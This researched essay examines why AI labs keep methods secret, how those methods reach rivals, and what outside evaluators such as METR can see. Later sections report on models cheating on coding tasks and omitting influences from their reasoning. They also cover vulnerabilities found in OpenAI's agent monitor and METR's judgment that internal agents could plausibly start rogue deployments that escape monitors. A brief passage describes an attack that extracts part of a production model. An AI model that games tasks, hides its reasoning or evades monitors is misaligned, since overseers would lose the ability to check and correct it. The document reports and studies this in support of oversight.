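By this standard, Google's 2023 rule was mainly about competition, since researchers could publish once the company had used their findings. DeepMind's six-month embargo looks similar, because a dangerous method will usually still be dangerous six months later. A delay can have a safety purpose, as with GPT-2, but in that case OpenAI explained what it wanted people to do with the time.

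A lab that cared only about beating its rivals would have been glad to publish the paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities. If DeepMind did block it, ordinary security practice or concern for its reputation explains the decision better than rivalry does.

GPT-4 is harder to judge because competition, misuse and legal exposure would each give OpenAI a reason to hide the training data. Sutskever's statement that competition mattered most is fairly credible, because safety would have been the more flattering explanation, but it does not rule out a legal motive. When Vincent asked about one, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

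The best evidence of a legal motive comes from Meta. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by a group of authors, court filings made public in 2025 included internal messages about training on LibGen, a large collection of pirated books. One message said that Meta would never publicly disclose that it had done so. Evidence this direct is rare, and it came out only because the authors sued. The messages concern one dataset at one company, so they do not show how much of the industry's silence about data has a legal motive.

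The effort of writing up results is probably an underrated reason that work goes unpublished. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former lab staff and concludes that benign causes, such as lack of time and results too incremental to write up, likely explain most unpublished safety work. The same is probably true of much capabilities research, where a lab may run thousands of small experiments that would never have become papers at a university either.

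A lab's motive is hard to infer from what it withholds. Anthropic, for example, has a rule against publishing capabilities research. It says it wants to avoid speeding up the field, but the rule also keeps its methods from competitors. Reviewers' written comments on rejected or delayed papers would help distinguish these motives, but labs do not normally release them.

### Why challengers publish more

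In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining its training method.

In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests. DeepSeek then compares each answer's score r with the group's scores, using the formula A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about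 −0.6. The group comparison replaces the second neural network that earlier methods trained to estimate how good each answer was.

DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model without showing it any worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and later added a stage on about 800,000 examples. Labs seldom publish their failures, but the paper also described two approaches that had not worked: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible steps the way a chess program searches through moves.

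DeepSeek left the training data and the full training code out of its R1 release. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts. The original paper also omitted R1's training cost. A version published in *Nature* in September 2025 put it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Neither sum includes the cost of research before the final training runs.

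Other Chinese developers disclose a similar mix. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 gave the architecture, the training stages and the amount of data, 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 explained a new algorithm for adjusting the weights during training and how it kept the run stable. In February 2026, Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The developers usually describe their data only in broad categories, so outsiders can seldom check whether it includes copyrighted books or the outputs of a rival's model.

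DeepSeek and Alibaba publish a lot but score poorly in Wan and colleagues' index, partly because it also covers data sources and how people use the models. A rival's engineers can learn a great deal from a technical report that leaves most of a regulator's questions unanswered.

A challenger gives up less by publishing than a leader does, because it has less of a lead to lose. Publishing can also bring in customers. A European bank that would never send its data to a server in China can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. Outside developers find faults in the model and write software for it at no cost to the lab, and free weights make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

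Recruitment also affects what labs publish, as it did for OpenAI in 2016. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed approach gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast, and that a company's real protection is its team and what the team has learned. He said publishing earns a company respect, which attracts talented people.

Meta's experience suggests that a company may become less open even when it trails its rivals. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because, unlike its closed rivals, it did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, after Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing safety. Meta was further behind the leaders than in 2024, which on the argument above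 should have made openness more attractive. But it was also spending billions of dollars on new researchers and data centers, so it had more to lose if competitors copied the results.

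## How secret methods reach rivals without theft

A secret method can lose its value without anyone stealing it. The people who developed it can move to a competitor or talk to friends there, products built with it may contain clues, and a rival's researchers may have the same idea on their own. The law permits much of this.

### Staff who change employers

Most of the leading American labs are in California, where an employer generally cannot stop its staff from leaving for a competitor. An 1872 state law voids contracts that restrain people from practicing their profession. The main exception covers people who sell a business and promise not to compete with the buyer. In 2008 the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrowly written non-competes, and since 2024 California has also treated non-competes signed in other states as void. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor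 quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is not illegal in California, but using confidential documents they took with them would be a problem.

Some other states let an employer block an employee's move to a rival without a non-compete, under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. The employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using its secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted this argument and kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months. California does not recognize the doctrine, as OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) pointed out when xAI sued over departing engineers. The federal trade secret statute also bars judges from restricting a person's new job merely because of what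 the person knows.

Departing staff may take their general skills with them but not their employer's secrets, and in AI research the two are hard to separate. Suppose an engineer who worked on the data-ordering trick moves to another lab. The engineer can use the skill of running data-order experiments anywhere, but the exact order that worked is a secret, even if the engineer carries it only in memory. The engineer also knows that data order is worth testing and that several promising orders failed, and a court could treat those facts as trade secrets too. But the engineer can't forget them on request, and the new employer may notice only that its recruit has good instincts about what to try. Much of a lab's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads, probably spreads this way.

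British law is more favorable to employers, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. If Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual efficiency gain is about right, a researcher who sits out a year returns with much less to offer a competitor.

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

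*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten firms. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Three in five therefore took what they knew to these direct rivals. One was Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of the Gemini models, who joined OpenAI in June 2026.

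DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but the ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. If so, secrecy partly defeats its purpose, because the lab loses researchers to the rivals it was keeping their papers from.

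The evidence for this is only a correlation, and several other things changed over the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products. That complaint is related to the publication rules, but DeepMind could have had the same problem without them.

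Anthropic took more of the people who left DeepMind than any other company, even though it has a stated policy of generally not publishing capabilities research. In 2025 it hired 22 people for every one it lost. This also counts against the theory, since researchers who quit mainly over the right to publish would have had little reason to go there. The dates fit poorly as well, because Google had already restricted publication in February 2023, before the quarter in which DeepMind's ratio stood at 12 to 1.

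A better test would compare fields, because DeepMind's six-month embargo reportedly covers generative AI but not fields such as robotics. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined, while the lab gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. This fits the theory, but it could also happen if rivals simply pay the most for language model experts. Zeki's description of the difference as a net loss is a little misleading. If two people join for each one who leaves, 100 departures include about 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals include about 31, so the number of them at DeepMind still rises.

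### xAI's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching xAI staff to get confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI and had instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She also wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", the Daily Journal reported, but it had sued only OpenAI.

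xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training techniques that Li understood. It also said OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update could not match Grok 4 on complex reasoning. This gave OpenAI a motive to seek xAI's secrets, but xAI still had to allege facts making it plausible that OpenAI had done so. Broadly, it needed to show two things:

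- Li had disclosed an actual trade secret to OpenAI.
- OpenAI had induced him to do it, or had known or had reason to know that he was breaking a duty of confidence.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the claims again. She found that xAI had not shown that Li revealed any secrets in the presentation, that OpenAI pushed him to, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that a different ruling could make them liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

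Lin found that the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal statute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that xAI gave notice of an appeal in July. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any of xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

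The case ended before xAI could get OpenAI's internal documents, so its dismissal does not prove that no secrets reached OpenAI. As with patents, a lab needs specific facts before it can examine a competitor's records, but those facts are likely to be in the records. Even with the records, the lab would have to work out how to prove that the competitor used a stolen secret inside an AI system, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the thorniest questions in such cases. Finished weights are just a long list of numbers, so the best evidence would probably be training code, experiment logs and staff messages.

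### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat. Its case concerns consumer hardware, not AI models, and its allegations are much more specific than xAI's. Apple also sued io Products, a device startup that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, who is now OpenAI's hardware chief. Liu worked on sensitive products during eight years at Apple, according to Apple's complaint (2026).

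Apple alleges that Tan used its internal codenames to question job candidates about unreleased products. It also says he asked one Apple employee to bring components she had worked on, including batteries and logic boards, to a "show and tell" session at OpenAI (MacRumors, 2026). If Apple can prove this, it will have shown improper conduct by one of OpenAI's own executives, which xAI did not. Physical parts and codenames are also better evidence than a conversation about reinforcement learning, where it is hard to distinguish a trade secret from general skill.

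OpenAI replied that it does not have or want any of Apple's trade secrets. In court it has accused Apple of treating "ordinary job interviews" as misappropriation, much the same defense that worked against xAI. But at a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, though he called Apple's request for a forensic inspection of devices and files a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI agreed at the hearing not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026).

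In counterclaims filed against Apple on November 27, OpenAI says an employee who left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple took confidential information about a new device and OpenAI's future hardware plans. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) also reports that OpenAI counts 400 people who have moved to it from Apple and accuses Apple of trying to intimidate others who might leave. Apple denies using the rehired employee to get OpenAI's information.

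It is unclear whether the court has granted Apple a preliminary injunction. An Apple spokesperson said in November that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information", but Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), which includes that statement, describes the injunction only as requested. The trial is due to start on July 19, 2027.

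Another California case suggests that hiring can become trade-secret misappropriation in the AI industry too. In April 2026, a federal judge barred a data-labeling company from using information it allegedly obtained from a competitor by interviewing and then hiring one of its employees, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

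### Talk and product clues

Researchers at different labs often know each other from university or earlier jobs, and secret methods can spread when they talk. OpenAI has never confirmed the architecture of GPT-4. In June 2023, three months after the model's release, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Soumith Chintala, who co-created the PyTorch software that most labs use, replied that he might have heard the same, and that people pass such information around but don't want to say it publicly.

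Eric von Hippel reported in 1987 that engineers at nearly all the small American steel mills he studied informally traded know-how with competitors, expecting favors in return. Such trading among employees of rival AI labs is hard to measure, because the people involved have little reason to admit to it. It can also be unlawful, since employees who reveal a secret break their duty of confidence. Talking in general terms about which research directions look promising is much safer legally.

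A product can also reveal technical details. A model's price and speed offer rough clues to its size, and outsiders can sometimes get more precise information. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand. The lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways, so an outsider who collects more than d of them can calculate d.

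In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in fees. This confirmed that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the technique harder. The hidden dimension is only one detail of the architecture, and knowing it reveals almost nothing about the training method.

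The most useful clue to rivals is probably that the product works at all. A lab deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on an uncertain idea learns a lot from seeing a competitor succeed with something similar.

### How rivals rediscovered reasoning models

Reasoning models are the clearest recent case. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret when it released a preview on September 12, 2024. But it showed other labs what to investigate by saying that it had used reinforcement learning, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think before answering.

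DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. It released the full R1 model and published its method on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1. Moonshot AI published a report on a broadly similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model the same day. The timing suggests that the idea had become fairly easy to find.

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His admission is good evidence because OpenAI had no obvious interest in making it and was also accusing DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek had already published the group-scoring algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1.

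Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the core method stayed secret after OpenAI released a product based on it. It is a weaker guide to how long OpenAI had the idea to itself. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff thought an internal project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. If Q* was an early form of the same work, as seems likely, the secret lasted about 14 months. OpenAI may also have kept improvements that DeepSeek did not find.

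### How long a secret lasts

Nobody has measured how long algorithmic secrets (unpublished ideas that make training or running a model better or cheaper) stay secret on average. The closest proxy is how long rivals take to match a leading model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months since 2023. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide for late 2026.

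| Comparison | Interval | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 preview to R1 | 4 months | Leaves out the time OpenAI had the method before release |
| Spread of the ten best models in late 2025 (Ho and colleagues) | About 4.5 months | Similar scores can come from different methods |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average | Leaves out models that labs have not released |
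| Chinese models behind the American frontier (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | Chinese labs also have less compute |

These intervals can mislead in either direction. A rival may catch up using its own ideas, distillation or a bigger computer, while the leader's method stays secret. Or it may know the method but lack the chips to use it. A developer can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in everyday use.

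Known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders usually learn of a secret only when it comes out. If a lab had 100 secrets, of which 50 leaked after six months and 50 lasted five years, someone studying the lab after one year would find only the 50 that leaked and might conclude that secrets typically last six months. The true average would be two years and nine months.

Methods behind visible new abilities probably leak sooner than methods that only save compute. When a lab releases a model with a new ability, like o1's reasoning, competitors start looking for the method behind it. A trick that saves a tenth of the compute gives them no such signal. It may stay secret for years, or several labs may have found it already. The evidence suggests that the main idea behind a striking new ability stays secret for a few months to about a year after release. There is too little evidence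 to make a useful estimate for the many small improvements behind a frontier model.

Labs cannot reliably tell how many of their secret methods are still unknown to rivals. If Anthropic and Google both discover the same method and neither publishes it, each may keep treating it as a private advantage. Researchers who have worked at both companies could say how much the methods overlap, but their confidentiality agreements usually forbid it.

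## What outside evaluators can and cannot see

Confidentiality agreements also bind the outsiders whom labs invite to check their safety claims. Evaluators who sign one may see test scores for unreleased models and question the researchers who built them, but the lab then has a say in what the public learns. Without an agreement, they have to work from the lab's published documents and the product it sells.

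### Four levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator works with | Claims it can test | Claims it cannot test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | Risk reports, safety frameworks and the reports that labs release with each model | Whether the lab published what it promised, and whether its argument holds together | Whether the figures are true |
| The released model | The model's answers and actions | How capable the model is, and whether a determined user can break its safeguards | Anything about models the lab uses only in-house |
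| Full reasoning text | The working that a reasoning model writes before it answers | Whether the model noticed the test or considered cheating | Whether the text includes everything that influenced the answer |
| Internal data | Records and staff interviews, under confidentiality terms | How fast models are improving, how staff use them and how well the lab monitors them | Whether the lab left something out |

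Companies vary widely in how much they disclose publicly. Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them on 100 items covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Only IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) scored higher than these companies, while Mistral scored 18 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The scores measure disclosure, so a company can earn a point for information that is alarming or even wrong.

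Labs sometimes publish alarming information. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider could not have found this by testing the public product.

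An evaluator with access to the released model can at least test it independently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this for the evaluation nonprofit METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, testing public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They found that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. One reason for this difficulty in general is that once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is better.

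Public models also show what a lab has only after a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see steady progress with one sudden jump at Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

Evaluators with internal access can test things that no customer could. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

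An evaluator with internal data does not necessarily have other kinds of access. When METR studied Anthropic's pace of progress in 2026, it saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

### Why labs hide the reasoning text

OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the option of monitoring the model's thoughts.

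The monitoring argument is that if customers could read the raw text, OpenAI would want to train the model not to write anything offensive or embarrassing there. The model might then learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them. OpenAI preferred to skip that training and read the text privately. This is a decent reason to keep the text from the general public, but a weak one for keeping it from safety researchers, who would be happy to read it raw.

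Good evidence supports the competitive argument. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reports training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. That model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47%. For a small model, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than repeating the stronger model's training method. A lab that shows customers its model's full reasoning is therefore also giving competitors effective training data for distillation.

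Other American labs made similar choices. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but with Claude 4 that May it began summarizing longer passages. It said only about 5% of passages were long enough to need this, and developers who wanted the full text could contact its sales team. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month, and developers complained that they could no longer work out why their programs went wrong.

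Researchers lose a good deal of information when a lab hides a model's full reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for two ways a model in training cheated on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions. A summary of the reasoning might preserve some of that advantage, but a researcher can't tell what it leaves out. Many academics therefore study models with downloadable weights, such as R1, and have to hope their findings apply to closed models.

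Even a model's full reasoning text can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. Although reasoning text that mentions cheating is strong evidence of it, the absence of such a mention is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

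A lab can show evaluators the full text of a model's reasoning without publishing it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, and METR saw that the model sometimes recognized it was taking a test. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the public report left out, including some longer extracts of reasoning, and said none of the redactions had changed METR's conclusions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

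METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside study of a frontier lab's research so far. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, AI could advance too quickly for people to keep it safe.

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

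Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. The access included measurements from both main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR still got more than it had expected.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the team agreed, but not all.

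The main public evidence is a composite test score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it, then divided the new slope by the old one. It estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to public tests than other companies' models.

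METR was more confident that computing power had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic had not started adding it to training any faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of twice. METR called this guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers had no agreed figure of their own. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, which seems right given that Anthropic's overall progress was only twice as fast as before.

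### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had used that right and whether a finding depended much on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative.

METR included a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

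Anthropic's explanation that the material could help other developers move faster is plausible for much of it. An estimate of how much each kind of research had contributed would help a rival decide where to put its own researchers. Even a forecast could help, because it would show which approaches Anthropic expected to keep producing improvements.

The missing evidence matters a lot to the conclusion. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A reader who thinks a shortage of chips or good ideas will soon slow progress cannot tell how carefully METR considered that possibility. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team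 might therefore have interpreted the same data differently.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told the British Parliament in a December 4 letter that this was a trade-off the company would keep assessing.

White was replying to the House of Commons business committee, which had asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused to provide it. Later that day the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked again, this time for a confidential copy, and set a deadline of December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in private.

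Byrne has a good point, because Anthropic had already shown the material to METR and so accepts that some outsiders can see it safely. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a parliamentary committee has many members and staff. But Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few of them read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

### The August risk report in two versions

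METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's risk report with a private one. Anthropic published the report on August 14, and it covered the company's models up to July 15. One question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross an early warning threshold in its safety framework.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

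The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but most readers would probably take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean there was still some way to go. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that wording probably wouldn't have helped a competitor. The evidence behind the estimate may have been sensitive, but Anthropic could have published its uncertainty without revealing any method.

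In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had to wait 83 days to learn this, and would not have learned it at all if METR had seen only the public version.

In its May review of the February risk report, which contained an earlier version of the case, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which had a small sample and poorly framed questions. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

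### Why redactions mattered less in the four-company report

Redactions caused far less trouble in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

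METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that the agents couldn't make these deployments very hard to shut down. It said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

The subject of the investigation probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator can describe how an agent might escape its monitors without revealing how the lab trained it, but has to discuss the lab's best methods to explain why models are improving faster. Redactions are therefore likely to limit studies of the pace of progress the most, because the safety evidence in them is largely the same information the lab keeps secret for commercial reasons.

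METR also had better publishing terms in this project than for its 2025 report on GPT-5, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. This time, the companies could withhold their own non-public information but had no right to approve the final report.

The companies still had a lot of power over the result. Any of them could have left the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the departure. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all of this and said that it stood by its findings. But the absence of a serious warning about one company does not show that the company has no serious problems.

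### Who checks the evaluator

The best argument for confidential access is that it lets outsiders check a lab's claims without helping its rivals. The August report supports this argument. METR found that Anthropic's public wording was too reassuring and said so, without publishing anything that would help another company train a better model. If Anthropic had been forced to choose between full publication and no access, it would almost certainly have chosen no access.

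This arrangement still depends on trusting METR, because no other outsider has the data needed to repeat its assessment. Anthropic could let in a second evaluator, and the disagreement within METR's team suggests that a second opinion would be worth having. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

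The lab also chooses which outside evaluators get access, so it can avoid testing more easily than if they had legal powers to inspect. In September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to what the institute would find, and White wrote in the letter that the company values working with the country's AI Security Institute.

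Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR staff have close social ties to lab employees, and METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people from evaluating Anthropic.

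During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Financial auditors have stricter rules about such offers but, unlike METR in this assessment, they take fees from the companies they audit.

METR rejected the argument in the February report and publicly disputed the wording in August, so it does not seem to simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But METR says that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. This could influence which criticisms it makes, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

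Anthropic has the most control over redaction. METR can tell readers that something important is missing, which is a safeguard, but it cannot overrule the company. Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that subject, so there was nothing to redact.

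### Proposals for stronger audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for such work. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and level 4 is continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These levels would help readers judge how far to trust a favorable audit. An evaluator who works mainly from records the lab supplies may catch mistakes and overstatements, but would struggle to catch a lab determined to hide something.

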